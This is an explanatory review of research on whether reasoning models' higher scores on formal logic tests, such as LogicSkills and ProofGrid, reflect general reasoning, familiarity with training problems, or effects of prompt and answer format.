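# Do reasoning models' gains on formal logic tests show general reasoning, or effects of format and training data?

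## The question and the competing explanations

Formal logic tests typically give a language model a few premises and several candidate conclusions, and ask which conclusions must be true if the premises are. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Reasoning models score far higher on formal logic tests than earlier language models did, sometimes by a very wide margin. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested whether models could show that an argument is invalid by describing a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 98.7% of the items, while the older GPT-4o, which lacks this training in reasoning, succeeded on 10.0%.

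Researchers disagree about what reasoning models' gains on formal logic tests show. The models may have learned to reason in a way that carries over to other tasks. They may have become better at the kinds of problem they practised in training, or at handling prompts and answer formats. All three could contribute to the same gain.

### Validity, countermodels and satisfiability

A formal deduction task is a problem whose answer depends only on the logical form of its premises. Rabern and colleagues give an example in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse: all raths are uffish; Zindle is a rath; therefore Zindle is uffish. The reader can see that the conclusion follows without knowing what a rath is. The argument is valid, which means that its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true. The premises don't have to be true in fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's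 *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* defines the same idea using models. A model of a set of sentences is a situation that makes them all true, and a conclusion follows when every model of the premises is also a model of the conclusion.

Exchanging the second premise and the conclusion makes the argument invalid: all raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; therefore Zindle is a rath. One situation is enough to prove this. It contains two things, 0 and 1. Both are uffish, only 0 is a rath, and "Zindle" names 1, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Logicians call such a situation a countermodel. It is one kind of witness, an object that proves an answer right, and it is harder to produce by luck than the word "invalid".

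A set of statements is satisfiable if at least one situation makes all of them true. An argument is therefore valid exactly when its premises and the denial of its conclusion are unsatisfiable together. For example, "all raths are uffish", "Zindle is a rath" and "Zindle is not uffish" cannot all be true, so the first two statements validly imply that Zindle is uffish. Programs called solvers, such as Z3, check validity by searching for a situation that makes the premises and the denied conclusion true. The argument is invalid if the solver finds such a situation, called a countermodel, and valid if the solver proves that none exists.

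### Training on checked answers, and scoring a test

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described the training of an early reasoning model in some detail. The model receives a question and writes a group of responses, 16 in this case. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward *r*. The training algorithm then compares each response with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

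Here G is the number of responses, and A_i is positive for a response that did better than its group. Training makes such responses more likely and the others less likely. Nobody grades the intermediate steps. During this training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer.

The checkable problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, so a logic test may resemble the problems the model was trained on. The reward gave equal weight to correct answers and to format, so the training affected both what the model answered and how it laid the answer out. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between designated tags. For mathematics, the answer also had to appear in a fixed place, such as a box, where the checker could find it.

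Many logic tests begin with a problem generator, a program that produces any number of new problems of one type, with answers. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator that works backwards from a conclusion. It adds premises that would prove the conclusion, then premises that would prove those, until the proof reaches a chosen depth. After doing this for several candidate conclusions, it breaks every proof but one by removing or negating part of a premise. Templates turn the result into English sentences with invented words, and the model has to find the one conclusion that still follows.

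The model's response may run to thousands of words, so an answer extractor, which can be a simple program or another language model, has to find the final answer. A scorer then compares that answer with the key. Where many answers could be right, as with countermodels, a solver checks the submitted answer instead. Small decisions at this stage affect scores. For example, *LogicSkills* gives no credit for an item if the model picks the correct conclusion but also a wrong one.

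### The three explanations

Gains on logic tests may carry over to other subjects because the training appears to encourage models to check their steps, go back and try other approaches. These habits should help with any problem that takes several steps. Wang and colleagues found that training on their synthetic logic problems raised a model's average accuracy on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points. Because the problems were made from invented words, they are unlikely to have leaked the answers to those benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. No finished solution existed for the model to recall, so this is strong evidence against plain memorisation. It is weaker evidence of transfer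 between subjects, because mathematics is one of the main things developers train these models on.

On the narrower reading, a model improves much more within its training distribution (the range of problems and styles it met in training) than outside it. For example, Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a small open model to run string-processing functions in reverse, finding inputs that give a stated output. It reached about 90% accuracy on new functions, but 6% on new functions that also changed the length of the string. Cheating on the familiar problems doesn't explain the drop, because the model mostly worked them out step by step. On the harder ones, it dropped that method and guessed whole strings until it ran out of space. Adding a related type of problem to the training restored much of the lost accuracy, so the narrowness came at least partly from the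 choice of training problems.

A format effect is a change in score caused by the layout of the prompt or the required answer, or by how the answer is extracted. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a base model (one without the reinforcement learning) and its reinforcement-trained version both answered a question about average speed correctly. The base model ended by stating that the correct answer was B, 5 m/s, while the trained version ended with the letter B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marked the base model wrong. Over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 points with one that accepted either form in the same responses. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, accepting either form removed 82% of the reported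 gain. These benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, not formal deduction, and almost none of the gain disappeared for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by another recipe. The size of the effect on a given logic test therefore has to be measured for the models in question.

In Lyu's figures, format accounted for 20.8 of the 30.6 points gained. The remaining 9.8 points reflected better answers, but the re-scoring can't distinguish general reasoning ability from practice on similar questions. A single gain can combine all three effects, in proportions that differ between models and tests.

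### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart when something about the test changes. Take the argument about Zindle again. Its presentation, meaning the wording, symbols and order in which a problem appears, can vary while its logical content stays the same:

| Presentation | The problem |
|---|---|
| English | Every clerk in the office is left-handed. Anna is a clerk in the office. Must Anna be left-handed? |
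| Nonsense words | All raths are uffish. Zindle is a rath. Must Zindle be uffish? |
| Symbols | ∀x(Fx → Gx); Fa. Does Ga follow? |
| Short story | Every guest who came off the late ferry that night paid in cash. It was raining when Ruth came off the late ferry and took the last room at the hotel, as a guest. Did Ruth pay in cash? |

Moving from one row to another preserves the answer but can make the problem harder. The story contains rain and a last room, which have no bearing on the answer, and the reader has to decide that "every" allows no exceptions. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) borrow a distinction from cognitive science between reasoning to an interpretation, which settles what the problem is, and reasoning from an interpretation, which derives the answer. A wrong answer to the story could arise at either stage.

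Other changes alter the problem itself, such as using longer chains of premises, a richer logical system (one that adds "or" or "for all", for example), or a different subject, like mathematics or law. The table shows what should happen to a reasoning model's advantage over an earlier model if a single explanation accounted for that whole advantage.

| What changes | Wide carry-over | Skill confined to the training distribution | Format effect |
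|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or symbols | Advantage persists | Persists in familiar styles, shrinks in unfamiliar ones | Persists while the answer format stays the same |
| Size of the problem | Persists, with a gradual decline as the work gets longer | Drops beyond the sizes met in training | Shrinks, since the earlier model has fewer correct answers for a better extractor to recover |
| Logical system | Persists once the prompt explains any new rules | Shrinks under rules absent from training | Persists while the answer format stays the same |
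| Subject matter | Appears in subjects without training problems | Appears mainly in trained subjects | Appears wherever tests use the same answer format |
| Answer format or extractor | Persists | Persists | Shrinks or disappears |

No single row is enough to decide between the explanations. A gain in a new subject could come from reasoning that carries over or from a format effect, and only changing the answer format or extractor can separate the two. A drop in scores on larger problems is also ambiguous. It could mean that the problems are at the edge of the model's training distribution, but a model that reasons soundly can show much the same drop when it reaches the limit on its response length.

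The middle column has a deeper difficulty because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) notes that released models' pre-training data are hidden, so nobody can cleanly attribute a later gain to a particular set of training problems. Its experiments use an artificial world in which the researchers specify all the data. For commercial models, a critic can always suppose that an apparently new problem closely resembles problems in the training data. If the training distribution is broad enough, skill limited to familiar kinds of problems and skill that transfers widely lead to the same scores on every test that anyone is likely to run.

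### A working definition of general reasoning

One testable definition of "general reasoning", based on the table, is success that persists when a problem's wording, size, logical system and subject matter change. This is a matter of degree, and any claim about it should specify which changes were tested.

Jiang and Zhai offer a strict version for a single rule. Their unit is a problem family, which includes larger problems governed by the same rule and equivalent presentations of each one. For one problem in K + 1 presentations, let C_k equal 1 if the model answers presentation k correctly and 0 otherwise. The condition is

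C_0 = C_1 = … = C_K = 1

and it has to hold throughout the family. A model that handles Anna, Zindle and the symbols but gets Ruth wrong fails it, even though its average over the four is 75%. The condition is demanding, since one careless slip violates it, and Jiang and Zhai accordingly report where in the family success gives way as well as whether it does. It is also lopsided. A finite test can reveal a failure, while success supports only the cases that the test covered.

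Showing generality across different rules and subjects requires more than this. The difficulty is what psychologists call construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this essential for benchmarks of abstract abilities such as reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends an approach from the 1950s that defines a capability by its expected relations to particular tasks and to other capabilities. On this account, reasoning shows up as a pattern across tasks such as syllogisms, number sequences and planning problems, along with links to abilities such as working memory.

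Psychologists have measured much of how people's scores on different reasoning tests correlate, and a good score on one kind of test helps predict scores on the others. Freiesleben starts from this human pattern but allows that language models may have a different one. Until someone has checked how a model's scores on different tasks correlate, a 95% on a logic test may support a much narrower prediction about the model than it would about a person.

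### Reasoning as an internal process

Some researchers hold that reasoning is a particular kind of process, and that a system without it does not reason, however well it scores. Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that a language model maps a context to probabilities for the next piece of text, and that outputs resembling reasoning reflect statistical regularities in that mapping, with no explicit logical mechanism and no guarantee of consistency. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal task. The written reasoning may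 help a model reach an answer without describing how the model reached it.

Test scores can rule out some processes, but they cannot settle this dispute alone, because two different processes can give the same answers to every item on a test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a stored table of addition problems with a general method for adding. The table fails on sums it does not contain, so testing it on new sums reveals the difference. But if a model has learned a general method that differs from the human one, Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to deny that it can add. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that if reasoning models became as reliable as systems that understand causes, their supposed lack of such understanding would no longer explain much. On reliability, the two camps want the same tests.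 Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory has published critical results, told Quanta that a system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not one calls that reasoning.

Evidence about how a model reaches its answers has to come from inside the model. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They gave it block-stacking puzzles that replaced the names of actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up", and recorded its internal activity each time an action came up. As the reasoning went on, the patterns for the same action under different names became more alike. When the researchers inserted patterns from late in successful attempts into the early part of new attempts, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The model seems to build and use an encoding of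 what an action does, independent of its name.

The same experiments also support explanations based on wording and training data. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the replacement words, although the puzzles were logically identical. When the names were random strings, the model recognised the puzzle type and translated the strings back into the original terms, which suggests contamination (test items, or near copies of them, in the training data). One model thus showed abstract encoding, sensitivity to wording and probable contamination on one kind of puzzle.

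### Competence and performance

Even someone who judges reasoning by results has to decide what a wrong answer shows. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's work on language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with a native speaker who knows the verb but slips and says "I swimmed yesterday". To avoid referring to knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and an anxious student may fail despite having it.

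*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output constraints among the things that can lower a language model's performance. Format had this effect on Lyu's base model, which could answer the question about Anna but got no credit for it. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model can also go from failing a problem to solving it just by writing a longer chain of thought. Part of the gap between an older model that answers at once and a reasoning model that first writes several thousand words may therefore come from how much work each one does. Kharlapenko and colleagues found some support for this. When they gave QwQ-32B's written reasoning to its base model, the base model formed similar encodings of the actions, only a little more slowly. They concluded that language models in general can form these encodings, and that reasoning models differ in producing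 the long text that makes use of this ability.

The distinction is open to abuse, because a determined defender can blame any failure on circumstances. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sets a reasonable limit by counting a failure against a capacity unless an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capacity. Researchers can test such an explanation by removing the supposed obstacle. Firestone recalls researchers who wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, and who raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was no longer a good explanation. The equivalent test is easy to run on a language model, since researchers can allow a longer response, or accept the answer in any clear form, and see whether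 the model still fails.

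## Tests that require countermodels and proofs

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, its most striking results were in competition mathematics and programming. The following spring, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that longer written reasoning had proved effective in mathematics but that its effect on other tasks was less clear. Formal logic is a useful test of this effect because researchers can require a countermodel or a proof as well as a verdict, and can check either one with a program.

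### Three logical skills

*LogicSkills*, by Rabern and colleagues, tests models on three exercises from introductory logic courses: translating sentences into logical notation (symbolization), proving that an argument is invalid by constructing a countermodel, and identifying which conclusions follow from the premises (validity assessment).

The items come from the two-variable fragment of first-order logic. First-order logic can express "every" and "some", the properties of objects and the relations between them. In the two-variable fragment, a formula may use only the variables x and y, though it may use each of them several times. That is enough for "a human chased a donkey that chased it":

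∃x∃y((Human(x) ∧ Donkey(y)) ∧ (Chased(x, y) ∧ Chased(y, x)))

Two variables aren't enough to express "if x chased y and y chased z, then x chased z", which needs a third. The restriction is useful because a procedure can decide whether any set of two-variable sentences is satisfiable.

The test has 1,500 items: 600 on symbolization, 600 on validity and 300 on countermodels. The symbolization and validity items are half in English and half in Lewis Carroll's nonsense words, while the countermodel items are in symbols. Z3 accepts any formula equivalent to the one in the answer key, and any correct countermodel.

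One sample countermodel item has seven premises about three properties (M, N and O), three relations (P, Q and R) and three names (a, b and c). The conclusion to refute is that c has property M. The model must describe a situation containing exactly three objects, 0, 1 and 2. Each property can apply to any of 8 sets of objects, each relation to any of 512 sets of ordered pairs, and each name to any of 3 objects. The number of possible situations is therefore

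8³ × 512³ × 3³ ≈ 1.9 trillion

A little reasoning cuts this down. Two of the premises are that nothing with M bears relation P to anything with M, and that c bears P to itself. So c can't have M, and any situation that satisfies all seven premises is a countermodel. Under two other premises, each object has exactly one of the properties and each property belongs to at least one object. Let object 0 have M, 1 have N and 2 have O, and let a name 0 and b and c both name 1. The remaining premises are true if P holds only from 1 to itself, Q only from 2 to 1, and R only from 2 to 0.

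Only 6 of the 512 ways of assigning the three properties fit the premises, so a random assignment would succeed at most about 1% of the time. By comparison, picking one of the six candidate conclusions at random on a validity item succeeds about one time in six.

The table gives the percentage of items that six of the ten models answered correctly.

| Model | Validity (English) | Validity (nonsense) | Symbolization (English) | Symbolization (nonsense) | Countermodels |
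|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 | 87 | 72 | 74 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 96 | 79 | 76 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 96 | 76 | 71 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 95 | 85 | 82 | 89 |
| o3 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 97 | 99 |

Across both languages, GPT-4o scored 86.3% on validity and o3 scored 98.8%, a difference of 12.5 points. When the models had to produce something checkable, o3 still led, and its lead grew to almost 89 points on countermodels. GPT-4o could usually tell what followed from the premises but could seldom give a countermodel for a conclusion that didn't.

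Models scored about the same in English and in nonsense words. The nine models other than o3 averaged 81.1% in English and 82.8% in nonsense words on validity, and 68.1% and 66.0% on symbolization. No model's two scores on a task differed by more than 7 points, and o3 scored 99% on validity in both languages. Models therefore don't seem to need familiar words to solve these items. But this is a weak test of that, because the English sentences are about things like whether Hazel chased every human, where knowledge of the world would neither help nor mislead.

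### Sampling error in the difference

The 600 validity items are a sample from the very large number that the generator could have produced, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. When two models answer separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions correct, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. With proportions of 0.988 and 0.863 and 600 items each, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 12.5-point difference, from 9.6 to 15.4 points.

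In fact o3 and GPT-4o answered the same items, so the exact calculation depends on how often one was right where the other was wrong. Let b be the number of items that only o3 got right and c the number that only GPT-4o got right:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The scores imply that b − c is 75 and that o3 made only 7 mistakes, so c is between 0 and 7. Across that range, the margin of error is 2.6 to 2.9 points, close to the first estimate. It could rise to about 4 points if every nonsense item had an English twin in the test, because there would then be only 300 separate problems. Even then, chance in the choice of items can't explain the difference. The first formula gives a countermodel difference of 88.7 ± 3.6 points.

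### Other differences between the models

A narrow confidence interval shows that o3 is better than GPT-4o at problems from this generator, but not that training in reasoning made it better. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3 from 2025, and they also differ in their training data and in how much they write before answering. OpenAI may also have trained o3 on problems like these, since a program can check the answers.

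The other models' results help only a little in answering the question. In the abstract published with the paper in October 2026, Rabern and colleagues contrast "conventional instruction-tuned" models, which were weak on countermodels, with reasoning models, which did well on all three skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored like the conventional models, but both can run with or without extended thinking, and the researchers don't state which setting they used. If thinking was off, the two models belong with GPT-4o, but if it was on, Gemini's 13% would be evidence that reasoning at length isn't enough to produce countermodels.

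Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, is a clearer case. It wrote out its reasoning before every answer, in responses 7.5 times as long as the other models' average, and scored 89% on countermodels. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an earlier Alibaba model more than twice its size, scored 15%. High countermodel scores are therefore not unique to OpenAI's training. Running Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off would be a better comparison because it would hold the model fixed.

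Part of o3's lead of roughly 22 points on symbolization may come from the prompts, which allowed only the formula in the response. A reasoning model such as o3 can still work through the sentence before giving its final answer, whereas GPT-4o, if it follows the instruction, has to write the formula immediately.

The countermodel test required a stricter layout, and an answer based on a correct idea could fail because it left out a predicate. Rabern and colleagues sorted the 2,010 wrong countermodels from the nine models other than o3. Of these, 72.7% were complete and well formed but wrong, usually because they made a premise false. The other 27.3% had missing or malformed parts. If GPT-4o's errors followed this pattern, and every answer with missing or malformed parts would otherwise have been correct, its score would rise only to about 35%, so layout can't account for most of the difference.

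### Proofs that a program can check

Showing that an argument is valid takes a proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) studies proofs with ProofGrid, a benchmark suite of 15 tasks. Most of the tasks are in propositional logic, where letters stand for whole statements and the only logical words are "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models and added a newer one, GPT-5.4, for some of the hardest tasks.

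Models write most of the proofs in NDL, a small language for natural deduction, the style of step-by-step proof found in logic textbooks. The prompt describes the whole language and gives examples. Each step names a rule, such as modus ponens, which derives B from A and "if A then B". For harder problems, a simpler version drops the named rules and allows a step to state anything that follows from at most five earlier formulas. A solver checks that each step follows. Arkoudas and Batzoglou added the limit of five after OpenAI's models tried to derive the goal from all the premises in one step.

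One of the easiest problems in the simpler version has eight premises and asks for a proof of A8:

| Premise | What the proof derives from it |
|---|---|
| A1 | (starting point) |
| ¬A2 → ¬A1 | A2, because A1 is true |
| A2 → A3 | A3 |
| ¬A4 → ¬A3 | A4 |
| ¬A5 → ¬A4 | A5 |
| ¬A6 → (¬A2 ∨ ¬A5) | A6, because A2 and A5 are both true |
| (A6 ∧ ¬A7) → (¬A3 ∨ ¬A2) | A7 |
| (A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6 ∧ A7 ∧ ¬A8) → ¬A1 | A8, in two steps |

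The last premise takes two steps because deriving A8 directly would require citing seven formulas. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4 all found this eight-step proof. Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, produced a roundabout proof with 16 intermediate results.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's second kind of task is gap-filling. They delete parts of a finished proof and ask the model to replace them, and they accept any replacement that makes the proof correct.

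### Surface slips and logical errors

A strict checker rejects a proof for one misplaced bracket. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a sound strategy in English but failed at an early step of the formal proof. The proof language parses "p and q and r" as "p and (q and r)", and the model had grouped p and q together. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore wrote a second, lenient checker. It repairs slips such as missing semicolons or confusing the left and right halves of an "and" statement, but stops at the first serious error, such as relying on a formula that the proof hasn't established.

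The table shows the percentage of correct proofs, with the lenient score first and the strict score second.

| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short proofs | 15 / 10 | 57 / 30 | 80 / 53 | 99 / 93 | 98 / 84 | 99 / 92 |
| Gap-filling | 1 / 1 | 45 / 37 | 77 / 56 | 94 / 88 | 93 / 84 | 92 / 89 |
| Faulty circuits | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 39 / 6 | 14 / 10 | 87 / 12 | 94 / 44 |
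| Combinatorial problems | 1 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 22 / 19 | 44 / 41 | 53 / 49 | 72 / 67 |
| Proofs from three axioms | 2 / 2 | 7 / 6 | 12 / 6 | 14 / 14 | 39 / 26 | 71 / 55 |

The circuit problems require a proof that at least one component of a circuit must be faulty. The combinatorial problems, which include colouring graphs and fitting pigeons into too few holes, use the simpler language. The last row uses a Hilbert system, a style of logic with three axiom patterns and modus ponens as its only rule.

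Strict format requirements can make a reasoning model's advantage look smaller or larger than it is. On short proofs, o3 led GPT-4o by 65 points under the lenient checker but by only 43 under the strict one. In Lyu's multiple-choice tests, strictness about format exaggerated the advantage.

Two DeepSeek models show this more clearly, and are a closer comparison because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 is a conventional model and DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a reasoning model. On short proofs, both scored 21% under the strict checker, but under the lenient checker R1 scored 60% and V3 scored 33%. With 400 problems, that 27-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points.

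Whether the strict or the lenient score is right depends partly on what counts as reasoning, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou give both sides of the argument. Even a brilliant logician would make mistakes in an unfamiliar notation, which is a reason to forgive slips. But the rules of NDL fit on a few pages, and the prompt includes worked examples. Someone who can't follow a short list of new rules arguably has a weakness in general reasoning, even if each inference is sound. The lenient score seems to be the better measure of whether a model can find a proof, though anyone who wants to rely on the proof needs the strict score.

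Some failures came from invalid or missing answers. Claude Opus 4 scored 57% on short proofs but only 14% on gap-filling, because it didn't return a valid set of answers for 135 of the 200 problems. OpenAI's o3 returned no proof for 20 of the 200 circuit problems, in one case with the explanation that a full solution would run to several hundred lines. Other models solved that problem in fewer than 100. These results provide little evidence about whether the models could have found the missing proofs with more persistence or a different prompt.

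Even some models that followed the instructions did worse at filling gaps in a proof than at writing a short one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on writing proofs and 75% on filling gaps, and Grok-4 scored 85% and 69%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that a model writing its own proof can choose a favourite strategy, while a model filling gaps must work out someone else's. If so, models may write proofs well partly because they can use strategies they have practised. But the two tasks use different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

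The newest models did well on most of these tests, but their scores still differed widely on the harder versions. In one harder version, the median proof had 399 steps and 45 gaps. GPT-5.4 completed 51% of the 50 proofs and GPT-5.2 completed 35%, while Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on ordinary gap-filling, completed none. Claude returned no meaningful answer for about half of the problems. Length doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, since the two GPT models were about as likely to complete the longer proofs in this set as the shorter ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suspect that how much is missing at each gap matters more.

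### Steps that models later reject

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also tested whether models would classify the steps in their own proofs as valid. They split the proofs that nine strong models had written for the combinatorial problems into individual steps. They then showed each model its own steps one at a time and asked whether the conclusion followed from the formulas cited. The models often answered that it did not.

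Their measure of this, the epistemic stability index, starts from *f*, the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one step the model later rejects:

Stability = 1 − ln(1 + 5f) / ln 6

A score of 1 means that the model never rejected one of its own steps, and 0 means that it rejected at least one in every proof. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 0.62, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, 0.27. Solving the formula for *f* shows that GPT-5.2 rejected a step in about 20% of its proofs, compared with 54% for each of the two lowest scorers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou instead read the 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance that one of GPT-5.2's proofs conflicts with its own judgments. Their figure is too high because the formula contains a logarithm, which makes small amounts of inconsistency lower the score disproportionately.

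It is concentrated in the proofs that failed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's incorrect proofs alone, the index was 0.14, meaning the model rejected at least one of its own steps in about 73% of them. In many of these cases, it could evidently judge a single step correctly but didn't use that ability while writing a long proof. This looks more like a limit on performance than a lack of competence. The model could also spend a whole response on one step when answering the separate questions. These results don't show where the competence came from. Deciding whether one formula follows from five others is a small, standard exercise that a model could have practised extensively in training.

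### Do abstract proofs exclude learned knowledge?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou make a larger claim for their tests, and their main example is o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, slightly better than o3. On the combinatorial proofs, it scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. With 300 problems, the margin of error on that 16-point difference is about 5 points, so the two models do differ on these proofs despite being nearly equal on the AIME.

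To explain such contrasts, the ProofGrid paper borrows psychology's distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and know-how. The paper argues that most tests let models draw on facts and shortcuts remembered from training, while ProofGrid's problems measure reasoning much more purely because their letters stand for nothing in particular.

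The o4-mini result fits this account, but it also fits other explanations. AIME grades only the final answer, a whole number, whereas every step of a ProofGrid proof has to be correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou don't say whether o4-mini had a tool such as a Python interpreter for the contest, which would help with calculation and search. o4-mini also tended to leave out parts of long proofs. Words such as "skip" and "omit", which usually mark an unfinished passage, appeared in 65 of its 200 proofs about circuits. A model can be good at contest mathematics and capable of abstract deduction but still do badly at writing out hundreds of lines in full.

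The claim that the tests exclude learned knowledge is too strong. Logic courses and textbooks routinely teach natural deduction, including its rules and strategies (assume the opposite, split into cases). Arkoudas and Batzoglou concede that NDL closely resembles languages that models have seen in enormous quantities. Their combinatorial problems belong to families well known in research on proof length. The circuit problems all follow one template, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that a model that has worked out how to solve one may be able to solve the rest. Later models may have had more direct help, because *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025), the shorter first version of the study, came with a public collection of more than 10,000 deduction problems and their proofs.

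In the Hilbert system, the eight models that proved that "if not A then not B" implies "if B then A" all took exactly 19 steps. On other problems, different models also often used the same axioms in the same order. The models may have learned these derivations from textbooks, or there may be only one short proof to find for each problem.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou apply a stricter standard to a rival test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles also meant to measure fluid intelligence. They object that nobody has shown that scores on it correlate with established measures, and they say that looking similar to a validated test isn't enough. By the same standard, ProofGrid's abstract appearance isn't enough to show that it measures fluid intelligence, which is Freiesleben's point about construct validity.

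The abstract notation excludes knowledge of a subject matter. No fact about donkeys or prime numbers will help with A1 to A8, and a model can't get credit for a correct answer reached by a bad argument. Models can still use knowledge of proof methods, as human logicians do, so it is more useful to ask how well a model performs when its usual methods become awkward. The Hilbert problems offer some evidence, because most came from the easier end of the same pool as the short natural-deduction proofs. People find Hilbert proofs much harder to write, so any reasoner should do worse on them, but the size of the drop varied a great deal between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and 99% on natural deduction, but 39% and 71% in the Hilbert system.

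## Effects of prompt and answer format

A model can lose marks on a logic test without making a logical mistake. It may state the right conclusion in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize, or reach the length limit before stating one. The required answer format may leave it no room to work through the problem. The prompt may also resemble tasks that the model was trained to answer in one word. Any of these can change the score, and the effect may be larger for one model than for another it is compared with.

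### Answers that the scorer cannot find

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the answer-extraction rule alone can change a score. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and Verma scored the same responses with three such rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.6% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

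Length limits can lower scores even more, especially for reasoning models, which write so much before they answer. With a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% with its thinking mode off. With thinking on, it used all its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Those two scores misleadingly suggest that thinking makes the model much worse. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model scored 93.2% even without thinking.

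Such choices also matter on tests other than *LogicSkills* and ProofGrid. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of language models' environmental decisions, short output limits left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. When the researchers let the models finish and extracted the choice afterwards, at least 96% of each affected model's responses became readable. A limit that is too short can therefore hide a reasoning model's advantage.

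Current models still have trouble with unusual answer formats. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave 15 reasoning models new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Most of the models, including the strongest, struggled to return their answers as the required list, and the researchers had to write rules to repair the output. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), an older, non-reasoning model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, almost never produced an answer in the requested format when the puzzles came as images, so its score on those puzzles is weak evidence about its reasoning.

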